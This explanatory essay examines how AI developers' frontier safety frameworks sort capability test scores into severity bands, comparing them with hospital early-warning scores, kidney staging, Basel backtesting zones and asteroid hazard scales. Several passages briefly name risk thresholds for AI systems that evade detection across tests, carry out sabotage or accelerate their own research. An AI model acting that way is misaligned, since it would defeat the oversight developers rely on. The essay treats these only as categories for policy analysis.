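# Turning continuous measures of AI risk into severity bands, and how the bands distort what is measured

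## What a graded risk scheme consists of and where AI uses one

A graded risk scheme sorts a measurement into one of a few severity labels and attaches an action to each label. Weather services, for example, use wind speed to assign a hurricane to a category. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI systems of their day) test whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, then rate it High or Critical. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework of this kind for AI in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by GovAI, an AI governance research institute. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also built on these frameworks.

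### The parts of a scheme

Every graded risk scheme has four parts. The *indicator* is a continuous or nearly continuous measure that assessors treat as a sign of how much risk a model poses, such as the share of attack tasks it completes or the length of the tasks it can finish unaided. A *band* is a range of indicator values with a single severity label, which some frameworks call a tier, level or stage. *Cut points* are the values that separate adjacent bands. The *response* is the action the scheme requires once a model is in a band, such as more testing, tighter security or a delay to release.

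Banding discards information, but one reason to use it is that the decisions it informs are discrete. A developer with a test score of 63 still has to release the model or hold it back, so some point on the scale must separate the two choices. A scheme sets that point in advance, before anyone knows how each model will score and before a launch date or a competitor's release influences the decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the company's two levels as thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments".

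A graded scheme also lets outsiders who know the score, the cut point and the promised response check whether the developer kept its word, without repeating the risk analysis. A promise to "take appropriate measures as risk grows" is too vague to check this way.

A developer that sorts risk scores into bands can still publish the score with the label. Much of the distortion that banding causes arises when the developer publishes only the label.

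### A worked series

In an invented example, seven successive models attempt the same 100 test tasks. A scheme sorts their scores into four bands: Low (below 20), Moderate (20 to 49), High (50 to 79) and Critical (80 or above).

| Model | Tasks solved | Change from previous model | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | – | Moderate |
| 2 | 31 | +9 | Moderate |
| 3 | 40 | +9 | Moderate |
| 4 | 48 | +8 | Moderate |
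| 5 | 52 | +4 | High |
| 6 | 79 | +27 | High |
| 7 | 81 | +2 | Critical |

Four of the models in the series are rated Moderate, two High and one Critical. The largest advance by far, from 52 to 79, doesn't change the label, but the step from 79 to 81, a difference of two tasks, does. The label changes only at the two smallest steps in the table, which together account for 6 of the 59 points gained. Suppose a High rating requires the developer to add safeguards before release, and a Critical rating requires it to add them before any further training. Then the developer takes on no new duty with model 6, but takes on the heaviest duty in the scheme with model 7, which scores almost the same.

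*Within-band drift* is a change in the indicator that does not change the label, like the 27-point difference between models 5 and 6. *Saturation* is the state in which the label no longer distinguishes between new models, as would happen if models 8, 9 and 10 scored 85, 90 and 96 and were all labelled Critical.

The invented scheme has no *calibration*, which means choosing cut points that correspond to something outside the indicator, such as expected harm. It therefore gives no reason for Critical to begin at 80 rather than 70. The scheme also treats each score as exact. A model whose true success rate is 79 could solve 81 tasks on a lucky run and land in Critical, which is a *false alarm*. A model whose true rate is 81 could solve 79 and stay in High, which is a *miss*. Some schemes guard against misses with an *alert threshold*, a lower cut point that triggers closer testing before a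 model reaches the cut point that triggers the response. An alert threshold at 70 would have triggered closer testing of model 6.

*Bunching* is an excess of reported values on the favourable side of a cut point, for instance a run of models that all score 78 or 79. *Stage migration* is a change in band averages caused only by moving cases between bands. For example, if the scheme's owner raised the start of High from 50 to 60, model 5 would drop into Moderate and the average score would rise in both bands, although no model had changed.

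### What the cut points are placed on

AI rules set thresholds on compute, capability or risk. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. A developer knows it before training starts, which makes it useful for deciding which models need testing, but two models with equal compute can differ widely in what they can do. A capability threshold describes in words what a model must be able to do to count as High, Critical or the like, and a developer can check it only once there is a model to test. A risk threshold concerns the likelihood and size of the harm itself, which also depend on the safeguards in place and on who might misuse the model. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 combined compute with capability. A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements after training, triggered a new assessment of what the model could do. Pure risk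 thresholds are rare. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the document OpenAI wrote for regulators covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Both definitions specify the size of the harm but not its probability, so neither is a complete risk threshold.

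### The developers' schemes

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to the textbook form. It defines a High and a Critical level for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it could significantly expand existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it could introduce ways with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, High includes the ability to automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Critical includes the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human involvement.

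The duties at High and Critical differ mainly in when they begin. At High, OpenAI must have security controls while it develops the model and sufficient safeguards before it deploys it. At Critical, the safeguards are due during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release the model, and it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. A model below High has no label because OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels in this version.

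A developer's duties at High depend on the area, though, so the rating alone is not enough to know what they are. In cybersecurity, High requires security controls, safeguards against misuse, and safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) before large-scale internal use. In self-improvement, it requires only security controls.

This version dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting it in August 2026. The company has meanwhile added gates that depend on a model's stage of use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to employee use, and from there to outside customers.

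Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses *critical capability levels*, each describing a capability at which a model, without mitigations, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company pairs these levels with early warning evaluations. These have an alert threshold, as defined above, which is a result indicating that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. The threshold allows for capability that keeps rising between rounds.

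Anthropic has moved furthest from discrete levels. Its early policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered steps that each had a list of required controls. At first the term covered both models and safeguards, but from October 2024 it covered only groups of safeguards, so "ASL-3" described the protection around a model rather than the model itself. In March 2025 the company dropped its commitment to define the next level's tests in advance, arguing that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Version 3, from February 2026, rewrote the whole policy.

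The July 2026 text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), keeps thresholds and does without a ladder. It lists four:

- help with chemical or biological weapons of known types, for people with basic technical training
- help with novel weapons of that kind, for well-resourced teams
- AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out consequential sabotage
- AI that automates or dramatically accelerates research in key fields, AI research first among them

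A model can cross one of these thresholds without crossing the others, and they are not combined into an overall grade. Anthropic lists its own plans for each threshold and, separately, its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are mostly claims that a developer should be able to defend with "a strong argument", such as the claim that using the model will not make small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic commits to meeting the industry recommendations itself only under stated conditions about its competitors.

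Anthropic defends the change by saying that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which controls will then suffice, and that a fixed list of controls for future models proved too rigid. It concedes that developers may now differ widely over what counts as good risk assessment. An argument is also harder for outsiders to check than a list of controls, which they can go through item by item, because judging an argument takes expertise and access to the evidence. Anthropic has tried to supply some of both through external reviews of its periodic risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, sets out its case on misaligned models as eight numbered claims, with verdicts such as "low", "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely", which are also grades but have no cut points.

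### The European and Californian rules

Developers can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the Code defines bands, called *systemic risk tiers*, for the large-scale risks it identifies. The tiers must be measurable, based on the model's capabilities, and set before the developer judges a model against them, but the developer decides where to draw them. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) follows this pattern. It covers four risks (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation), defines tiers by capability and attaches mitigations to each tier. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer adds mitigations and assesses it again.

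OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) addresses both the European Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), and it uses numbered tiers. For cyber offence and for biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical definitions almost word for word, and Tier 1 adds a lower band that the Preparedness Framework lacks. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, so the tiers are best read as a translation of that framework for regulators.

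The document has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks is better handled by monitoring after release. It has three tiers for loss of control, which OpenAI calls exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. The middle tier describes a model that broadly matches an expert's work on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. This combines two capabilities in one band, though a model could have the first without the second.

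OpenAI, not the legislature, drafted the tiers that it presents in California. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk with specific thresholds, which Anthropic addresses in other compliance documents, while its own policy uses the term in its plain meaning. So the laws push developers towards publishing how they grade risk, but two developers' bands need not match, and a "Tier 2" from one company is not evidence about a "Tier 2" from another.

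### From test score to band

In the worked series, the label is calculated from the score. Hardly any developer's scheme works like that, because the thresholds are described in words. All six of OpenAI's definitions describe what a model could do or help someone do, in phrases such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice. Only one includes a measurable rate. Critical self-improvement can mean a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. In the framework for regulators, OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but the table of tiers contains descriptions and examples, with no scores.

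OpenAI scores every covered model on automated tests before deciding whether it has crossed a capability threshold. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a level of performance that the company chose beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached the capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for "deep dives" such as laboratory studies and attempts by outside experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. It reaches its finding through what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and the company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations.

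A scheme of this kind therefore has two cut points: a numerical one on the test, which prompts an inquiry, and a verbal one about the real world, which determines the band. The two can give different results, and OpenAI expects them to. Some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a model that passes them has not necessarily reached it. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

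Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold can take weeks, as it did with OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that the company could not rule out Critical capability, based on internal test results and expert assessments. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still cited preliminary evidence that the model "may meet" the threshold. After more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model did meet it, the first that the company had placed at that level. The scheme's most serious label was therefore unsettled for 25 days. OpenAI's working rule for such periods is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when the company cannot show otherwise. The burden of proof then matters as much as the cut point, because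 a model can enter a band when its tests are inconclusive.

A threshold that includes a number can still require judgement, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research does. One way to meet it is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. For that, Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capability, and it must be plausible that much of the doubling comes from AI doing research and engineering, so that the trend seems likely to speed up further. As the policy explains, progress multiplies from year to year, so doubling the rate means squaring the yearly factor. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

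METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and measured something close to this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own capability index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the cut point of 2. METR used the rate before October 2025 as its baseline, whereas Anthropic's policy compares progress with both the rate the company would expect and the fastest extended progress it has seen, each without significant help from AI. If AI was already speeding up research before October 2025, METR's baseline is too high for the policy's comparison and the true multiple is larger.

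People with access to much the same evidence then placed Anthropic on different sides of the line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. In a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she said that from her reading of the report and the policy, it looked as if the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed. Anthropic had found the question hard since the start of the year. In February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

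In November Anthropic issued two determinations, both quoted in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company states that it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a securities filing of 10 November, it states that the company has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both can be true. The words "observe or expect" allow the company to meet the threshold on a forecast before any model meets it. The rate of progress is a property of the company's research as a whole, so a scheme that gives each model one label has no place to record it.

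## How medicine, banking and asteroid monitoring build graded scales

Hospitals, bank supervisors and astronomers sorted measurements into severity bands long before AI developers did. They publish enough detail for outsiders to estimate how often a band is wrong. Their schemes differ in how they combine several indicators, whether they grade the level of a measurement or its change, how they allow for chance, and whether readers see a band or a number.

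### NEWS2: readings banded, added up and banded again

British hospitals measure the same few vital signs in nearly every adult patient, several times a day. The National Early Warning Score, now in its second version (NEWS2), combines these readings into one total, which determines how soon someone checks the patient again and who does it. The Royal College of Physicians launched the score in 2012, and the National Health Service in England made NEWS2 compulsory for adults in acute hospitals in 2019.

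The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) assigns each vital sign zero points in its normal range and one to three points in the ranges outside it.

| Vital sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
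| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused or not fully alert |

A patient on extra oxygen gets two more points, so totals run from 0 to 20. A total of 0 to 4 means Low risk, 5 or 6 Medium, and 7 or more High. The Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) sets the minimum frequency of checks at every 12 hours for a total of 0, every 4 to 6 hours for 1 to 4, and every hour for 5 or 6. From 7, staff must monitor the vital signs continuously. Between 1 and 4, a registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to call for help. At 5 or 6, the nurse must tell the medical team immediately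 and request urgent assessment by clinicians trained in acute illness. At 7 or more, the hospital sends an emergency team with critical care skills and often moves the patient to a ward with closer supervision.

Because NEWS2 bands its inputs before adding them, several tiny changes in a patient's readings can raise the total sharply. An invented patient who breathes 20 times a minute, with a saturation of 96%, a systolic pressure of 111, a pulse of 90 and a temperature of 38.0, scores 0. If each of those five readings worsens by one unit (a tenth of a degree for temperature), the total is 6 and the patient needs an urgent assessment. Yet a patient whose pulse climbs from 51 to 90 while their breathing quickens from 12 to 20 stays at 0. Few patients sit on five cut points at once, though, and adding up several signs usually evens out the distortion from banding any one of them.

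Adding the scores also catches patients whom a rule about extreme readings would miss. A patient can reach a total of 12, well within the High band, without any reading that scores 3. The Royal College of Physicians cites an analysis of almost 104,000 admissions that compared the original score with 44 sets of single-reading triggers. The total separated patients who deteriorated from those who did not, while the single-reading triggers set off many more alerts. The College at first treated one extreme reading as equivalent to a total of 5. In 2017 it downgraded that trigger to a review by a ward doctor, because experience had shown that a total of 5 or more was a much more specific sign of danger.

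Scores like this one are simple by design, because staff apply them under time pressure and must be able to remember, add up and audit them without a computer (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, 2026). Most such scores come from expert consensus or manual analysis of observational studies, and NEWS2 draws on both. The committee adjusted the points for each vital sign by clinical opinion. It set the cut points for the total after checking how many alerts each would produce and how well the score predicted deaths in hospital. It worried that a score that was too sensitive would overwhelm hospitals, and that one that was not sensitive enough would bring help too late.

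Among 2,003 emergency-department patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, 5.5% of those whose first score was 0 to 4 died within 30 days. The figure was 11.3% for scores of 5 or 6, 13.3% for 7 or 8, and 27.6% for 9 or more. Mortality rose with the score, but the cut at 7 separates two groups with almost the same death rate, and the High band combines patients scoring 7 or 8 with those scoring 9 or more, who died about twice as often. For these patients, a cut at 9 would have marked a bigger change in risk.

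#### What happened when researchers tested the cut points

The most detailed test of the thresholds comes from one large hospital in Birmingham. Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, examined 100,362 admissions over nine months. They took the first score from each 24 hours of a patient's stay and checked whether the patient died or unexpectedly went to intensive care in the next 24 hours. They recorded 258,678 scores and 580 such events.

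| Cut point | Scores at or above it | Events caught, of 580 | Alerts per event caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3,824 | 153 (26%) | 25 |
| 5 | 13,793 | 268 (46%) | 52 |
| 4 | 26,484 | 318 (55%) | 84 |

At the key threshold of 5, NEWS2 missed more than half the events. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them, but the last column understates how many extra alerts each additional event would require, because it averages over all the alerts. Moving the threshold from 7 to 5 adds 9,969 alerts and catches 115 more events, or 87 extra alerts for each. Moving it from 5 to 4 adds 12,691 alerts and catches 50 more events, or 254 for each. Anyone choosing a threshold needs these marginal figures to judge whether the extra alerts are worth answering.

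The workload also depends on how often staff take readings. A threshold of 5 produced 5.3 alerts per 100 patients per day counting only each patient's first score of the day, 12.3 counting the highest score, and 37.6 counting every score. If each alert took an hour of a clinician's time, the hospital would need 1.1, 2.6 or 7.8 full-time clinicians per 100 beds. More frequent testing gives each case more chances to reach the threshold, and under NEWS2, staff should take readings more often as the total score rises.

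Pankhurst and colleagues did not support applying the threshold of 5 uniformly across their hospital. They feared that alerts would draw doctors away from the other methods needed to find the half of sick patients that the score misses. They also noted that there is little evidence on how many lives are saved by responding to alerts. The Royal College, by contrast, considers that later evaluations have confirmed its thresholds.

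Much of this disagreement comes from which patients and scores are counted. Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score*, counted every complete set of readings from 251,266 admissions at five hospitals. In patients without a particular breathing problem, a threshold of 5 on the original score caught 72% of readings taken in the 24 hours before a death. The Birmingham team had excluded patients whom doctors had decided not to resuscitate, who accounted for 943 of the 1,076 deaths outside intensive care. It had also limited the weight of patients whom staff already knew to be ill and were measuring repeatedly. When the team counted all scores instead, the c-statistic (the chance that a score preceding an event is higher than a score that does not) rose from 0.78 to 0.85, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

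The result was different again in a third population, 898 patients whom a hospital's rapid response team was already assessing. In *The predictive power of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2*, a threshold of 5 caught 92% of the patients who died, had a cardiac arrest or went to intensive care within 24 hours, but it also flagged 84% of those who did not. Because nearly everyone was flagged, the label gave the team almost no information. This saturation came from the choice of patients rather than from any change in the scale.

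The College's attempt to adjust the scale for one group of patients also had mixed results. Some people with chronic lung disease retain carbon dioxide, and too much oxygen harms them, so doctors aim for a saturation of 88 to 92%. On the original score, such a patient could get three points for low saturation and two for extra oxygen, and so reach the urgent threshold while within the target range. The College feared that staff would give more oxygen to bring the score down, so it added a second oxygen scale to NEWS2 for these patients. When Pimentel and colleagues tested it on patients with the documented condition, the threshold of 5 produced fewer false alarms but caught only 81% of readings before a death, down from 91%. Using the second scale for the wrong patients risked doubling the workload.

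Many hospitals now record vital signs electronically, so software could use the exact readings, but the College asks hospitals to keep the bands and thresholds unchanged so that staff who move between wards and hospitals share one scale. Pankhurst and colleagues trace part of the alert problem to the score's origin on paper, when ward staff could quietly filter alerts that software now sends automatically. They point to the American hospital group Kaiser Permanente, whose algorithm includes laboratory results and other illnesses. It produced only 2.8 alerts per 100 patients per day, specially trained nurses reviewed them remotely, and deaths within 30 days fell among the patients it identified. That result reflects the algorithm and the nurses' review together, so it doesn't show how much the finer score contributed.

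### Kidney staging: change as well as level, and two axes

NEWS2 grades a patient's state at one moment. The acute kidney injury scale from KDIGO (Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes), an international body that writes guidelines for kidney doctors, also grades how much the patient's condition has changed. The scale uses creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter too little of it. Muscle produces creatinine, so healthy people differ in their usual level, and a reading that is normal for one person can signal serious damage in another.

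A patient enters stage 1 of acute kidney injury when creatinine reaches 1.5 to 1.9 times its usual level, or rises by at least 0.3 milligrams per decilitre within 48 hours. Stage 2 covers 2.0 to 2.9 times the usual level. Stage 3 begins at three times the usual level, but a patient with acute injury also enters it if creatinine reaches 4.0 milligrams per decilitre or dialysis starts. Falling urine output can also place a patient in any of the stages, and the worse of the two results counts.

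The absolute level protects patients whose kidneys were already failing, for whom a threefold rise would come far too late. But it also means that the stages don't consistently reflect the amount of new damage. A patient whose creatinine goes from 0.6 to 1.7 has nearly tripled it and is in stage 2, while a patient who goes from 3.8 to 4.1 in two days has added 8% and is in stage 3. The first qualified by change and the second by level. The relative rule also needs a baseline. When a patient arrives without an earlier blood test, the doctor has to estimate the usual level, and the estimate can decide the stage.

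In the worked series, a relative rule would catch the jump that the four bands missed. If a developer had to investigate any model that scored at least 1.5 times as much as the one before it, only model 6 would qualify, since 79 is 1.52 times 52. An absolute cut at 80 would still catch model 7, so the two rules together would mark both the large advance and the high level. But ratios work poorly at low and high scores. A rise from 2 tasks to 4 is a doubling and may mean nothing, while no model can score 1.5 times as much as one that scored above 66 out of 100. Anthropic's former trigger for a new assessment, a fourfold rise in effective compute, was also a relative rule, but compute has no such ceiling.

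KDIGO grades chronic kidney disease on two measures. It divides the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how much blood the kidneys filter, into six categories. It divides the amount of albumin, a protein, in the urine into three. The resulting grid has 18 cells, which KDIGO colours by four levels of risk. An abnormality must usually have lasted more than three months before a doctor diagnoses chronic disease, so that a temporary dip doesn't produce a lasting label.

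The grid keeps information that a single scale would lose. A patient with near-normal filtration and heavy protein leakage can get the same risk colour as one with much weaker filtration and hardly any leakage, but their doctors can still see from the two coordinates that they have different problems. A similar grid would have a separate cell for a model that is strong in only one of the two abilities in OpenAI's middle loss-of-control tier.

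Using two axes does not remove the problems at each cut point, including the main threshold for chronic kidney disease. Doctors commonly diagnose the disease when filtration falls below 60 millilitres per minute (for a standard body size). Because filtration declines with normal ageing, some researchers have proposed different cut points for different age groups. Chesnaye, van Diepen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Non-linear relationships in clinical research* that a patient's diagnosis could then change around a birthday even if their filtration has not. They accept that categories help doctors explain risk to patients and policymakers, but object that a category treats everyone in it alike and that a wide top category can hide a steep rise in risk.

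### The Basel zones: cut points from the laws of chance

Bank supervisors built their scale around how often luck alone moves a case across a line, a question the vital-sign and kidney scales leave open. The Basle (now Basel) Committee sets international standards for bank supervision. Its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) applies to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses. Each day the model estimates a loss that trading should exceed on only 1 day in 100. The bank holds capital in proportion to that estimate, so a model that underestimates risk saves the bank money.

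Supervisors check the model by counting *exceptions*, the days on which the loss was larger than the estimate. A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate model should have 2.5 exceptions on average. If each day is independent of the others, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X=k)=\binom{250}{k}\,0.01^{k}\,0.99^{250-k}$$

The probability of no exceptions is 0.99 to the power of 250, or 8.1%. Adding the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to a given count gives the probability of that many exceptions or fewer. The committee starts the yellow zone at the first count where this total reaches 95%, and the red zone at the first count where it reaches 99.99%.

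| Exceptions in 250 days | Chance of this many or fewer if the model is accurate | Zone | Added to the multiplier of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.11% | Green | 0 |
| 1 | 28.58% | Green | 0 |
| 2 | 54.32% | Green | 0 |
| 3 | 75.81% | Green | 0 |
| 4 | 89.22% | Green | 0 |
| 5 | 95.88% | Yellow | 0.40 |
| 6 | 98.63% | Yellow | 0.50 |
| 7 | 99.60% | Yellow | 0.65 |
| 8 | 99.89% | Yellow | 0.75 |
| 9 | 99.97% | Yellow | 0.85 |
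| 10 or more | 99.99% (for 10) | Red | 1.00 |

Under the 95% rule, an accurate model has a 10.8% chance of a false alarm, about twice the 5% that the rule seems to imply. Such a model has four or fewer exceptions 89.2% of the time, and any higher count falls in yellow or red. The cumulative probability passes 95% only when five exceptions are included, but yellow already starts at five. If yellow started at six, the false-alarm rate would be 4.1%.

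The committee also published the same calculation for models that underestimate risk, which gives the miss rates. Readers can use its figures to work out how often models of different quality fall in each zone.

| Share of days the model really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
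| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with 98% coverage, which has twice as many exceptions as it should, still lands in green 44% of the time. One with 97% coverage, which has three times as many, stays out of red 78% of the time. These faults are not trivial, because if daily results follow a normal distribution, a risk estimate that covers 99% of days is nearly 25% larger than one that covers 97%. No single cut point keeps both false alarms and missed faults low. Rejecting models at seven or more exceptions would cut false alarms to 1.4% but pass 37.5% of the models with 97% coverage. For that reason the Basle Committee rejected a single threshold and set two cut points, with a zone for inconclusive results between them.

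In the yellow zone, the supervisor presumes that the bank's multiplier should rise, and the bank has to show that its model is sound to avoid the increase. It might break the results down by trading unit, or show that an exception came from trades made after the model had produced its estimate. In the red zone, the increase is automatic except in extraordinary circumstances. Banks get a chance to defend their models in the yellow zone because many accurate models can land there. If 90 of 100 banks had accurate models and 10 had models with 97% coverage, about 10 of the accurate models and 6 or 7 of the faulty ones would land in yellow.

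Within the yellow zone, the capital multiplier rises almost continuously. The committee chose the increase for five exceptions by asking how much extra capital would make up for the fault in the bank's model. Five exceptions in 250 days imply 98% coverage. Under a normal distribution, the estimate would have to be about 1.14 times larger to cover 99%, so the multiplier rises from 3 to roughly 3.4, an increase of 0.40. Each further exception, up to the red zone, adds only 0.10 or 0.15. The biggest step is therefore at the edge of the green zone, where one bad day can raise a bank's capital requirement by 13%.

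Later rules kept these proportions. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version effective from January 2023, starts from a multiplier of 1.50 and raises it to between 1.70 and 1.92 in what is now the amber zone and to 2.00 in the red, so five exceptions still add 13% and ten still add a third. For individual trading desks, the committee uses a hard limit. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, must replace its own model with a standard formula. The 1996 figures imply that a desk whose model produces exceptions at five times the intended rate would pass the 99% test about half the time. With a penalty this heavy, the committee has accepted that the limit will miss many more faulty models in return for almost no false alarms.

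All of these rates are calculated rather than measured from supervisors' actual performance, and the calculations assume that days are independent, which they are not in a market crisis. Ten exceptions in one turbulent month may all have the same cause, and the Basle Committee acknowledged that this could call for a different response from ten separate failures. A loss just above the estimate also counts the same as one ten times as large, although the committee tells supervisors to worry more about the larger one.

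### Torino and Palermo: a band and a number for the same asteroid

Astronomers publish both a band and a continuous value for the same hazard, so anyone can watch the two side by side. The Torino scale, which they use to inform the public, gives an asteroid a whole number from 0 to 10 according to its probability of hitting Earth and the energy it would release. The Palermo scale, which specialists use, compares the asteroid with the ordinary background risk from space:

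$$PS=\log_{10}\frac{P}{f_B\,\Delta T},\qquad f_B=0.03\,E^{-0.8}$$

Here *P* is the probability of impact, Δ*T* is the number of years until it might happen, and *E* is the impact energy in megatons of TNT. The term *f*<sub>B</sub> is the yearly chance that some object with at least that much energy hits Earth. A value of 0 means the asteroid poses as much risk as all comparable or larger objects together over the same period. A value of −2 means it poses a hundredth as much.

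In late December 2024 a survey telescope in Chile found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. It was about 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. In late January 2025 the impact probability passed 1%, which put the asteroid at Torino level 3. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. By 24 February it had fallen to about 0.004%, and the asteroid was back at level 0.

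From late January until the peak, the impact probability tripled while the Torino level stayed at 3. For an object of this size, level 3 covers probabilities from 1% almost to certainty, so 3% and 50% would have received the same label. The Palermo value changed with every revision. For an impact of 8 megatons eight years away, the background term is about 0.045. A probability of 1% then gives a Palermo value of −0.66, 3.1% gives −0.17, and 0.004% gives −3.1.

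The probability rose from 1% to 3% because astronomers knew more about the asteroid's path, not because the asteroid was becoming more dangerous, whereas a rising test score suggests a more capable model. Astronomers begin with a wide range of possible paths, and Earth takes up a small part of it. Each new observation narrows the range, so as long as Earth remains inside, it takes up a growing share and the probability rises. Once Earth falls outside, the probability drops to almost nothing. For an asteroid that will miss, the probability usually rises and then suddenly falls.

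The flat label therefore did less harm than it might seem, because astronomers needed to keep observing whether the probability was 1% or 3%. The official description of level 3 already includes the expectation that new observations will most likely bring an object back to 0. A single level is a reasonable summary when the right response stays the same, but it is too coarse for specialists deciding which asteroids deserve telescope time. The level also doesn't depend on the time left before the encounter, though under the level 3 description officials need to pay attention only if the encounter is less than ten years away. Publishing both scales serves both audiences and takes little extra work.

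### What carries over to AI

AI developers lack the record of outcomes that doctors and bank supervisors use to check their cut points. The Birmingham researchers had 580 deaths and emergency transfers from nine months in one hospital, and a bank gets 250 results a year. The record of AI catastrophes is close to empty, which proves little about the risk. If 50 frontier models were released and each had a 5.8% risk of causing a catastrophe, there would still be a one in twenty chance that none did. No one could use such a record to decide whether Critical should begin at 70 or 80.

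Astronomers also work with very few recorded disasters, but they can still calculate the probability of an impact because asteroids follow known laws of motion and more observations reliably narrow the estimate. They can also estimate the background rate used in the Palermo formula. No comparable law converts a score of 79 on a hacking test into a probability of damage, which depends on who uses the model, what they attack and how well the targets defend themselves. Most of the harms in question also have no agreed background rate.

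In *Risk Tiers*, a memo based on an Oxford meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue that tiers for AI risk should be based on expected harm wherever developers can estimate it. They consider cybersecurity the best candidate because past attacks provide a baseline and systems for reporting incidents already exist. They also expect small harms to appear before large ones, because models will exploit easy flaws in weak systems first. Where estimates are too uncertain, as with the severity of losing control of an AI system, they recommend basing tiers on detailed scenarios, or on capability alone if that fails too.

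We can hope for warning from small harms only if progress is gradual. A developer that released models 1 to 5 of the worked series could learn something from minor incidents at each step. But model 6 scores 27 points higher than model 5, so the developer might learn little about it from model 5's incidents.

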